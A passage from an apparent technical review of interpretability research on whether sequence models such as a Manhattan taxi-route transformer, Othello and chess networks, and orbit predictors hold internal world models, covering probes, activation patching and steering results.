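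The map for the random-route network contains streets that could not exist, such as one labelled north-west that heads east, and others that would need flyovers. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues took valid rides and changed one direction at random in about 20% of them, the same share of rides that the network got wrong. The map from these altered rides was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network does not simply have the right map and make occasional errors in transcribing it.

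The comparison doesn't account for a network that loses track of its position. Such a network may make a run of moves that would be legal somewhere else in the city, and the algorithm would then draw a false street to a place where those moves fit. Changing a single direction at random doesn't reproduce this error, so the impossible streets don't show whether the error is in the network's map or in its estimate of its position.

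### Forced detours

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent predictions cause practical problems. At each step of a ride, they sometimes replaced the network's choice, with a certain probability, by another legal move that still left a route to the destination. The replacement was either random or the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability.

When each move had a 50% chance of being replaced, 97% of the random-route network's rides were valid under random detours and 93% under the least-likely ones. At 75%, these figures fell to 74% and 51%. The networks trained on shortest routes failed at much lower replacement rates. A 1% chance of replacement reduced their valid rides to between 52% and 69%, and a 10% chance reduced them to below 10%.

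The accuracy figure reported in the press comes from these networks. PC Gamer's *New MIT study shows what you already knew about AI* quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of streets reduces accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The experiment replaced 1% of individual moves rather than closing streets. The random-route network still completed at least 99% of rides at that rate, so the figure doesn't apply to it.

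In Othello, the network trained on random games still played at least 96% of games without an illegal move at every detour rate. For the championship network, a 1% chance of replacing each move at random reduced the share from 100% to 66%. About 45% of 60-move games would contain a detour at that rate, so roughly three-quarters of those games contained an illegal move. This result is better evidence of a weakness than the network's compression score, because it counts only illegal moves and doesn't penalise a preference for good ones. The perfect score without detours is less informative, since a network that always plays its top choice from the same starting position plays the same game every time.

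The least likely moves can provoke fewer illegal replies than random moves do. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* reports results for a chess network trained on 10 million random games. The network made an illegal reply in 51.6% of games against an opponent that always made the least likely move, 67.3% against one that moved at random, and 97.2% against one that chose the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply.

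Vafa and colleagues conclude that generative models "can perform impressive tasks with incoherent world models" and that this incoherence makes them fragile on related tasks. By their definition, a network recovers the world model only if it can generate every legal sequence and no illegal ones. This definition concerns only outputs, whereas most work on Othello and mazes uses "world model" to mean something inside the network. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes the result as near-perfect directions without an accurate internal map, but tests of a network's outputs cannot establish whether it has such a map.

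### Reading and moving the taxi's position

For each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the layer 18 activations over rides that passed through it, then subtracted the overall average to get a difference-in-means direction. On new rides, they identified the current intersection with 99.7% accuracy by finding which intersection's average was nearest to the activation. They identified 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections on these rides correctly at least 90% of the time.

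Vafa and colleagues had already found that a probe could read the position, but not whether the network uses it. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by changing the encoded position, which they call *teleportation*. In the four-corner town, if the prompt gives A as the origin, D as the destination and S as the first move, the taxi is at C and the right next move is E. Teleporting the taxi to B means subtracting the direction for C from the activation and adding the direction for B. If the network uses the encoded position, it should then choose S, which leads from B to D and is illegal from C.

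They made the equivalent edit at layer 11 in 200 Manhattan scenes, and the network chose the right move for the new position in 93.0% of them. It never did so without an edit, and did so in 8.0% when the edit used the directions of random intersections. They had chosen the edit's layer and strength using these same scenes, but the edit also worked on a much larger set, where it succeeded in more than half the scenes for 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections they could test. Edits using directions from a trained probe succeeded in at most 59.0% of scenes, although the probe read positions with 98.1% accuracy.

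### Streets and a goal compass

A map has to show where each street leads as well as list the intersections. Beckmann and colleagues tested the model for this in two ways.

In the first test, they added an intersection's direction to a neutral activation, gave the network a move, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most at the next step. The correct next intersection ranked first among 4,516 candidates for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

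For the second test, they trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict which intersection a move in that direction would lead to, including moves the taxi didn't make. On intersections left out of training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% when the correct answers were shuffled. A probe that had only memorised where each street led could not do this. The first test shows that the network computes where a move leads, and the second shows that much of this information is already present before the move.

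The network also has a separate signal for the direction of the destination, a *goal compass*. Beckmann and colleagues sorted activations into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination and averaged each group. If μ*ᵦ* is the average for the group with bearing θ*ᵦ*, measured from the mean of all the groups, the compass has two axes:

v₁ = Σ cos(θ*ᵦ*) μ*ᵦ* and v₂ = Σ sin(θ*ᵦ*) μ*ᵦ*.

They scaled both axes to the same length and projected an activation onto them. The angle between the two readings gave the bearing of the destination with a median error of about 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a new bearing at every step, the taxi travelled in that direction with about the same median error. The street grid caused very little of this error, because the best available routes would have been off by only 1 degree.

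Removing the compass shows that the network handles legality and direction separately. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that reached the goal fell from 94% to 23%, but about 99.5% of moves were still legal. Removing two random dimensions instead had no effect on arrivals. Unlike the accurate readings of latitude and longitude, these results are also evidence that the network uses spatial information.

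### How a network with a good map gets lost

The network finds its current position partly from its record of recent positions. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, when Beckmann and colleagues removed the position information at all earlier moves, they could identify the current intersection only 14.8% of the time. Keeping the latest earlier position raised this to 60.0%, and keeping the last six raised it to 91.7%. An error can therefore affect later steps, but a few correct earlier positions can correct it.

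Most failures occur in situations that were rare in training. The median distance between origin and destination is 32 moves for test rides between random pairs of intersections, compared with 9 for training rides. Beckmann and colleagues looked at points where the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such points made up 5.4% of these test rides and only 0.1% of ordinary ones, but 57.4% of the illegal turns occurred there.

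At these points, the network's signal for the correct intersection is weak. Its strength depends partly on the destination, and Beckmann and colleagues don't know why. When they replaced a nearby destination with a distant one and left the moves unchanged, the signal weakened in 86.5% of cases.

The network stores intersections in superposition, so when the signal for the correct intersection is weak, interference can make the signal for a wrong one the strongest. The network may then choose a move that is legal at the wrong intersection. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues took activations from rides that were going well and added the direction representing a wrong intersection. With the strongest edit, the network's top move became illegal in 48% of cases, and each time it was legal at the added intersection. Adding a random direction of the same strength produced illegal moves in 12%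 of cases.

They also classified 1,681 illegal moves that the network had made by itself. In 53.4%, a wrong intersection had the strongest signal. In 16.2%, a signal was active that normally makes the network end the ride. Another 6.0% were chance results of random sampling, because the network had given illegal moves a total probability below 0.1%.

In 23.9% of cases, the right intersection was still the most active, but the illegal move would have been legal at one of the 12 next most active. This criterion is weak because a random intersection allowed the illegal move about 32% of the time, so 12 random ones would almost always include one that did. Better evidence is that the most active wrong intersection allowed the move in 55% of these cases.

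Many slips are harmless because the network gives similar directions to intersections with the same legal moves, which Beckmann and colleagues call *affordance packing*. The direction most similar to an intersection's own belongs to one with the same legal moves 61.0% of the time, compared with less than 10% for random pairs. In the four-corner town, A and B would have similar directions. A network that confused them would still predict S, which is legal from both, and could recover its position before choosing between E and W. On long Manhattan rides, the wrong intersection was the strongest at 1.52% of steps, and the network returned to the right one within five moves in 67.8% of those cases.

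Affordance packing also explains why we learn so little from checking single moves here. The intersections the network is most likely to confuse are often ones where the mistake doesn't immediately lead to an illegal turn.

### What the compression score measures

One can also measure compression inside a network. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) takes two sequences that lead to the same state and divides the number of neurons active after both by the number active after either. In transformers that write out intermediate steps while tracking a state, this ratio was close to 1.

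Beckmann and colleagues made a simpler comparison for the taxi network, using 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. They identified the intersection that the network had recorded at the end of each route. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had recorded the correct, shared intersection for both routes.

The failures arose during the continuations. To show this, Beckmann and colleagues kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination:

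| Moves to the destination | Compression | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 5–11 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 12–20 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 21–30 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 31–45 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| 46–60 | 0.40 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 0.17 | 9.18 |

For the same routes to the same intersections, the network scores almost perfectly when the destination is near and very badly when it is far away. A score of 0.50 therefore mostly reflects how often the network loses track of its position on the long rides that follow. It doesn't mean that the network fails to recognise half of all shared intersections.

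A high compression score can also be misleading, because a network can make the same wrong predictions after two different routes. Early in the training of a smaller taxi network, compression was already 0.40 when only 1.8% of long rides stayed on real streets. The score is therefore informative only for a network that can already navigate.

The score may also partly reflect the original network's short training, a single pass through its data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) reports a compression score of 0.65 for a smaller network trained on the same routes for six passes. But Beckmann and colleagues measured only 0.52 on the network of this kind that Teoh and colleagues released, so the benefit of longer training is uncertain.

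### Repairing the position signal

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should prevent them. Beckmann and colleagues followed each ride on the real map and, after every move, added the direction for the true intersection to the activation at layer 11. These are the results:

| Test | Without repair | With repair | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
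| Successful rides with 75% detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The repair prevents about two-thirds of the illegal rides, which is good evidence that a weak position signal causes many of them. Results on the other two tests improve less. Strengthening the right signal doesn't remove the noise from other intersections, and it may not stop the network from ending a ride too early. In a larger run of the detour test without repair, 10.7% of rides ended in the wrong place. The repair also uses a layer taken from the teleportation test, so an edit designed for this purpose might work better. So far, Beckmann and colleagues' explanation accounts for a substantial part of the detour and compression failures, but the repair doesn't show that it accounts for most of them.

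The researchers also gave the network the correct position at every step. The experiment therefore shows that the rest of the network can use a reliable position well, but it doesn't show that the network can reliably keep track of its position by itself.

### Whether the map is incoherent

The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues showed that the network's behaviour doesn't consistently match the streets, and that checking whether its next moves are legal doesn't reveal this. Both findings hold whatever the network has stored. Anyone who relied on it for directions would get lost on some long rides and on many with frequent detours.

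They did not show that the stored map is wrong, and for the random-route network it seems to be largely right. Beckmann and colleagues' tests still left 7% to 23% of streets unconfirmed, depending on the test and how strictly one counts, and some of these may be missing from the map. The original diagnosis holds up better for the networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, because fewer than 20% of intersections could be reliably identified inside them.

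Vafa and colleagues cared about the map because a network that recovered a city's structure from routes alone could provide a map that nobody had drawn, and similar networks might reveal unknown structure in chemistry or genetics. Beckmann and colleagues found the map inside the taxi network by labelling its activations with the true intersection at every step, so they needed the real map first. Their method can check a network against a known world, but it doesn't yet extract the map of an unknown one.

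## How data, tokens and training objective shape the state a model keeps

The taxi network trained on random routes has a largely accurate map of Manhattan, but the networks trained on shortest routes do not. Next-token training rewards a network only for predicting the right probabilities for the next move, and many states can share the same probabilities. Whether a network keeps the full state therefore depends on how easily it can compute that state and whether its training makes the state useful.

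### Why averaging steps gives a position

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies transformers with one or two layers trained on 20-step walks on a grid. Each walk starts at (0,0), and each step goes left, right, up or down. In one version the walk returns to the start, in another it ends at either (−4,0) or (4,0), and in a third it returns to the start without entering four blocked squares. Each training walk is chosen at random from all the walks that meet the conditions. The transformers learned to predict the next step from up to eight earlier steps about as well as possible.

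The position and the number of steps taken determine the odds of everything that can follow. The network sees only the steps, so it has to add them up, and its first attention layer does most of this work. The layer attends about equally to every step so far. What it copies from step *i* is almost exactly a sum of a constant *b*, a vector **a** for the direction of the step and a vector **p** for its place in the sequence. After *t* steps, its output is therefore

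*b* + (1/*t*) Σ **a**(*cᵢ*) + (1/*t*) Σ **p***ᵢ*,

where *cᵢ* is the direction of step *i*.

The vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down, so opposite steps cancel. After right, right, up and left, the walker is at (1,1), and the middle term is ¼**a**(right) + ¼**a**(up). In general, it is

(*x*/*t*) **a**(right) + (*y*/*t*) **a**(up),

which is the position divided by time. The last term depends only on *t* and grows roughly with its logarithm. Together, the terms fix both the position and the time.

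In all 36 transformers, a linear probe could read *x*/*t*, *y*/*t* and log *t* just after the first attention layer, with an R² between 0.84 and 0.99 on held-out states. In the main networks, these three numbers also predicted the activations with an R² of 0.86 to 0.99, so the activations contained little else.

The blocked squares, at (±1,0) and (±3,0), make it possible to test whether the network keeps more than it needs for the next step. At (−2,0), (0,0) and (2,0), the walker can only go up or down, with equal probability. A network could give all three positions the same activation without worsening its next prediction, but the activations after attention still differ between them. According to the researchers, this is because averaging provides the position with little computation, whether or not the next step depends on it. The MLP block then reshapes the activations towards the next-step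 probabilities, and the R² for position and time drops, in one network to 0.08.

Recurrent networks, which update a single running state instead of looking back at earlier steps, predicted almost as well. Probes could recover the same three numbers from their activations, but those numbers explained only 48% to 79% of the variation in the activations. A network's architecture therefore affects how cleanly it separates the position from everything else.

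This shortcut works because the order of the steps doesn't affect where the walker ends up. Averaging the moves can't give the colours of the discs in Othello, where the order affects the board. The experiment is also weak evidence about unfamiliar input, since training drew about 179 million samples from at most 65,536 possible eight-step sequences.

### Which states a network treats alike

A network can represent a state without relying on it to learn something new. Three authors of the taxi study and one new colleague proposed a test of this. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call it an *inductive-bias probe*, after the term for how a learner extends a few examples to new cases. For Othello, it works like this:

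1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1. Move sequences that lead to the same board get the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record the labels it predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, and measure how often two sequences receive the same prediction.

One score measures how consistently the network gives the same label to sequences that reach the same board, and the other measures how well it separates sequences that reach different boards. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table compares a transformer trained on Othello with one that starts from random weights. The last column gives each model's accuracy after fine-tuning on a more natural task, deciding which colour has more discs.

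| Transformer | Same board, same label | Different boards separated | Which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks trained on Othello don't use the board as a basis for learning new tasks. But the last column shows that training on Othello helped a great deal with a task that depends on the board, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. The random labels may partly explain the mismatch. A network that represents each square would naturally treat two boards that differ by one disc as similar and give them the same label, and the test counts this as a failure to separate them.

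They also report that the scores correlate with performance on three such tasks, at between 0.46 and 0.97, but they leave out the signs. Recomputing the correlations with accuracy from their published scores gives the same sizes but negative signs, so networks that did better on the probe did worse on the new tasks. A single untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this pattern, so it may mean little, but it doesn't support the probe as a predictor of transfer.

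The networks were worse at telling two boards apart when both allowed the same legal moves. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 at separating such boards and 0.63 at separating boards with different legal moves, and all five architectures that Vafa and colleagues tested showed this gap. Vafa and colleagues infer that the networks group boards by their legal moves. The grouping is only partial, since 0.46 is well above zero. Boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways, which could help explain the gap.

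Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network, which also contained an accurate map. A network can therefore group states by their legal moves and still represent each state separately.

Transformers also did poorly on a line of five positions, scoring 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The position on this line is the number of steps right minus the number of steps left, so a model could find it by averaging the steps. But averaging over *t* steps shrinks the difference between neighbouring positions to 1/*t*, which is a hundredth by the end of these 100-step sequences. This may be one reason why averaging works for eight steps but less well here.

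### Planets, and what the tokens leave out

The best-known result in the paper concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G*m*₁*m*₂/*r*².

A program that searches for formulas found a different force law in the transformer's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When the researchers replaced the transformer with a simple predictor that was given the true masses and positions, the program recovered Newton's law every time. They conclude that the transformer had learned heuristics for particular tasks instead of one physical law.

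The planet's mass affects the force but can barely be inferred from its orbit around a much heavier sun, which complicates the test. The researchers partly allowed for this by including the forces at two points of each test orbit in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the results were just as poor.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the tokens. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own random vector. Nothing in the input showed that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501, so the network had to learn the order of the bins from the orbits. A linear probe on the trained vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit became four fuzzy clusters. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate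 the distance *r*.

To find out what a better spatial map requires, they trained small transformers on sine waves. With D training tokens and V bins, the shortfall from a perfect map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33).

Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and compensating for that takes roughly 2.2 times as much data. Increasing the vectors beyond about eight dimensions hardly helped. The formula comes from small experiments, and the benefit of more data slowed at larger scales. But using far fewer bins still gave a much better map than 7,000-bin networks did.

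Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but small errors accumulate as the network predicts from its own output. Liu and colleagues reduced this buildup by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training. With the best amount of noise, networks with continuous input predicted orbits more accurately than the best networks with bins at every dataset size tested.

An accurate map was still not enough to produce Newton's law. With a context of 100 positions, probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the pattern reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough in principle because, for a short time step Δ,

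**r**(*t* + Δ) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ) + Δ²**a**(*t*),

where **a** is the acceleration due to gravity. A network with a longer context can instead fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it. That gave better predictions, so ordinary training had no reason to favour forces.

The reply by Liu and colleagues explains why the original network had a poor spatial map, but it doesn't overturn the whole result. They used a single planet and the same solar mass for every orbit, so the acceleration depended only on position. Their linear probes show only that the force can be decoded, and they did not repeat the fine-tuning test on new solar systems.

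### Shortest routes and random routes

The choice of routes affects the taxi networks more than any other factor Beckmann and colleagues compared. An intersection counts as decodable here if the difference-in-means method identifies it at least 90% of the time on new rides.

| Training routes | Decodable intersections | Streets identified by a probe | Long rides with no illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|
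| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% |
| Nearly shortest ("noisy") | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% |
| Random | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% |

The network trained on shortest routes is smaller than the other two and had far less data, so its results don't isolate the effect of the routes. The other two networks are the same size. Counting repeated passes, the one trained on nearly shortest routes processed 8.4 billion tokens and the one trained on random routes processed 4.7 billion. More training therefore can't explain the random-route network's advantage, although its data contained more distinct routes.

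A likely reason is that random routes take every legal turn at an intersection, while shortest routes leave out turns that lead away from the destination. A network can predict shortest routes well from the direction of the goal and a rough estimate of its current position. All three networks had a usable representation of the goal's direction.

The figures in the table are low partly because of the method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-route network, a trained probe identified the current intersection with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for difference-in-means directions, so the activations contain much more information about position than the table indicates. But edits along the probe's directions moved the taxi successfully in only 20.5% of cases, so the network probably does not use the information in that form.

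### Training a network to predict its own next state

Changing the training objective is another way to encourage a complete state. Teoh and colleagues add a small network *q* that predicts the transformer's next final-layer activation from its current one and the next token:

*ĥₜ*₊₁ = *q*(*hₜ*, *xₜ*₊₁).

The added loss penalises the difference between this prediction and the actual activation. Another term compares the token probabilities that the predicted and actual activations produce. The small network is needed only during training.

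They prove that if the next-token probabilities are exact and *q* predicts the next activation perfectly, then *hₜ* contains everything in the past that matters for predicting the future. In the proof, one reads the next-token probabilities from *hₜ*, chooses a token, uses *q* to get the next activation, and repeats these steps to the end of the sequence without consulting the earlier tokens.

The grid walker shows why ordinary training gives no such guarantee. In the version with blocked squares, the next-step probabilities are the same at (0,0) and (2,0), so a transformer could end up with identical final activations at both. After a step up, the probabilities differ, but the transformer can compute them by attending to all the earlier steps. The small network *q* has no access to those steps. If the two activations were identical, it would have to make the same prediction for (0,1) and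 (2,1), so the added loss pushes the activations apart.

Teoh and colleagues report that, on random taxi routes, training a network to predict activations raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and the success rate with frequent random detours from 85% to 95%. It also reduced the effective number of dimensions in the final activations from 160.1 to 52.7. Training a network to predict the next eight tokens instead gave the same success rate with detours and nearly as few dimensions (57.7), so only the better compression score is specific to predicting activations.

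Beckmann and colleagues tested the released networks and found a smaller difference in compression, 0.556 compared with 0.523. But a probe identified 94.8% of streets when applied to the network with the added objective and 81.9% when applied to the one without it. The network with the added objective also lost its position less often, at 0.24% of steps instead of 0.56%. These results fit the objective, because predicting the state after a turn requires information about where the street leads.

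### Legal moves first, exact positions later

Beckmann and colleagues also followed one of the smaller random-route networks through 300,000 training updates. It learned which moves were legal and which direction the goal was in before it could reliably tell intersections apart. Early in training, intersections with the same legal moves had similar activations, and the network separated them more gradually.

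After 3,000 updates, 21.8% of intersections were decodable at least 90% of the time. The share rose to 71.1% after 10,000 updates and 95.1% after 30,000. Edits to the taxi's position took longer to become reliable. They worked in most test scenes for 66.7% of intersections at 30,000 updates and for 88.1% by the end of training.

The grouping by legal moves in the Othello networks might therefore be a stage of training rather than a permanent substitute for the board. The evidence comes from only one training run on one task, and nobody has tracked the same sequence in Othello.

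### Too few games, or too much strategy

Othello-GPT represents the board less well when it is trained on championship games than on random ones. Strategic play could be the reason, since players avoid many legal moves, just as shortest routes avoid many legal turns. The championship dataset was also far smaller. Karvonen suspected this was the main problem, so he trained his chess networks on 16 million human games.

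The chess networks' accurate board representations and largely successful edits show that a network can learn the board from games played with a purpose. The earliest chess networks made far fewer legal predictions when trained on fewer games, and so did some language models trained on random Othello games. A shortage of games can therefore cause poor results even when the games involve no strategy.

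The chess result doesn't settle how much strategy matters in Othello, because it comes from a different game and most of the Lichess players were amateurs, who probably reach a wider variety of positions than champions do. The taxi results suggest that goal-directed data can also leave out useful information, even with plenty of training. A direct test would be to train the same Othello network on equal numbers of random and expert games, at several sizes.

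A network trained on human games can also keep information that random games don't contain, such as a player's skill. Skill helps predict the next move, even though it isn't part of the position. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was 90.5% accurate on the 16-layer network and 69.3% accurate on a network with random weights.

### One network, several rule sets

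Training data can also come from several worlds at once. *MetaOthello* describes networks trained on two variants of Othello at a time, with 20 million games from each. Some variants change the rules, and one keeps the rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

The network's board directions for the ordinary game and the game with scrambled tokens looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. After the best rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. A single rotation also turned activations from the ordinary game into ones that produced nearly perfect predictions in the scrambled game, at every layer except the last. The network had evidently learned to represent the board in the same form for both sets of tokens.

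Games with different rules are harder to combine because the same moves can lead to different boards. In one Othello variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a flanked line. If a move flanks B4, C4 and D4, ordinary Othello flips all three, but the variant leaves C4 unchanged. Until a later move is legal in only one of the games, the network has to allow for both boards.

The model uses mostly the same directions for both games and adds a signal where they conflict. The MLP block in the fourth layer writes this signal mainly for squares whose contents differ between the two boards, and an attention head in the fifth layer passes it on. The researchers tested this circuit on sequences that were still legal in both games. Among moves legal in only one game, they measured the share of probability that went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Steering the circuit in one direction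 raised this share from 0.48 to 0.68, and steering it in the other lowered it to 0.01. Steering another head in the fifth layer had no effect.

The network did not keep both boards when few training games stayed legal for long under both sets of rules. In a second variant, players place discs next to their own and remove flanked discs instead of flipping them. Of 20 million training games, only about 19 would still be legal in both this variant and ordinary Othello after ten moves, and at most one after twelve.

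On longer sequences that were legal in both games, a probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate in the fifth layer, but a probe for the variant's board was only 67% accurate. Steering the second layer towards the variant raised the variant probe's accuracy to 77%. The network can therefore recover some of the variant's board, but by default it mostly keeps the board that its training data make far more likely.

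## Testing whether a chess network represents future positions

The chess and Othello networks in earlier sections had to infer the present board from a list of moves, and probes and edits showed that they did. Those results don't show whether a network also represents later moves and chooses its current move because of them, an ability researchers call *look-ahead*. A network needs only the present board to predict legal moves, but to play well it could also use future positions, such as the one that will arise if White gives up a knight and Black captures it. Researchers have studied look-ahead most closely in Leela Chess Zero, or Leela.

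### A network that receives the board

Leela is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network's *policy* output gives a probability for each legal move, and its *value* output estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy without the search, so the network picks a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. A bot that used a slightly smaller Leela policy network, also without search, reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

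Leela takes the board as input, so it provides no evidence about whether a model can infer a board from moves. The input also separates the player's own pieces from the opponent's, a distinction Othello-GPT had to learn.

Each of the 64 squares has its own position in the sequence, like a token in a language model, and attention heads can connect any two squares. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves at the squares where those moves start and end, so they looked there.

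We can't tell from Leela's training whether it looks ahead. The network learned to match the results of searches run by an earlier version. It could do this by working through some of the moves itself or by recognising positions where a certain move is usually best.

### Activation patching on one puzzle

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move. In their main example, White wins in three:

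1. White's knight moves to g6 and gives check.
2. Black's pawn captures the knight, which is the only legal reply.
3. White's rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

To find out where the network stores the information behind its first move, they used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of the network into another:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability *p* of the knight move.
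2. Make a small change to the position so that the knight move no longer wins. Here the change is on h6, where a piece would block the line between the rook on h4 and Black's king.
3. Run the network on the changed position and save its activations.
4. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activation at one square in one layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run.
5. Measure how much the log odds of the knight move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), have fallen. Repeat this for every square and layer.

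A large fall means that the activation at that square held information that the network needed and that differed between the two positions. This method doesn't need a probe to supply a direction, unlike the edits to Othello boards.

In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers, patching h4 had the largest effect, and h4 is where the rook will land two moves later. In the late layers, the largest effect came from patching g6, the square from which the network reads the score of the knight move.

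### Results across 22,500 puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at least 50% and a much smaller network gave each at most 10%. The smaller network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

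The researchers also selected the changes to each position. A change could add or remove a pawn or move another piece. It had to reduce Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% while hardly changing the small network's output. This was meant to isolate information that Leela uses but simple rules of thumb don't capture.

Patching the landing square of the third move in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares other than the changed square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

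One attention head, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. It often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first (from h4 to g6 in the example). The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting only this pair's weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so the network either has other routes for this information or depends on it less.

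Jenner and colleagues also found 22 heads that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. To test whether these heads compute the consequences of the third move, they stopped the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information away from the square where it lands. In the example, this would prevent the rook heads from passing on what a rook on h4 attacks. The test used only puzzles that continued beyond the third move, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

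They also trained a probe to predict where the third move lands. It receives the landing square of the first move, *t*, and gives every square *y* the score

(U*h*ᵧ) · (V*h*ₜ),

where *h* is the activation at a square and U and V are learned matrices. The highest score was on the right square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. That baseline doesn't show how well one could guess the square from ordinary features of the present board. The puzzle selection partly addresses this, since the small network gave the third move a low probability even when it saw the position in which to play it.

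In the conference version, Jenner and colleagues report that the findings also hold for Leela's value output, which shares its main layers with the policy.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the first move in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move, the effects were small and a probe did only slightly better than it did on a random network, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

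The results depended on which moves landed on the same square. Patching one of White's future moves had the largest effect when Black's preceding reply landed on the square White had just moved to, as when Black captures a sacrificed piece. The effect was smallest when White's future move landed on the square Black had just moved to. The same order held for the third and fifth moves and, less clearly, for the seventh. Head L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move in some puzzles, so the network seems to reuse some components for moves at different distances into the future. But L12H12 mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in lines that didn't.

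Cruz also looked for signs that Leela considers more than one line. From over four million puzzles, he selected 609 in which Leela split its probability between two first moves and each led to a clear continuation. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

This result shows that each line's later move supports its own first move, but not that the network compares where the two lines lead. We would expect the same result from such a comparison, but a simpler explanation also fits. The two first moves share most of the probability, so anything that weakens one will strengthen the other.

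### When the right move disappears

Cruz noticed that L12H12 sometimes attended to the squares of the winning line even when Leela chose a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied such failures systematically. To find which move the network favored after each layer, they set the outputs of all later layers to zero and applied the usual policy output. In 8,648 puzzles, this gave the correct move at an intermediate layer, but the network's final output was wrong. By comparison, 23,601 puzzles met the original study's criteria for being solved.

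An intermediate layer could find the correct move by luck. For example, early layers favour captures, and 77.9% of the correct moves in these "forgotten" puzzles are captures. Luck is a less convincing explanation when the correct move lasts almost to the end of the network. In 63.4% of the puzzles, it lasted through the final layer's attention heads, with only one MLP block remaining.

Signs of look-ahead appeared in these puzzles too. Patching the landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and a probe identified that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues then removed the single attention weight in L12H12 in the forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after the next-to-last layer. This displaced the right move from first place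 in 29.9% of them. Look-ahead therefore contributed to some of these right moves before the network discarded them.

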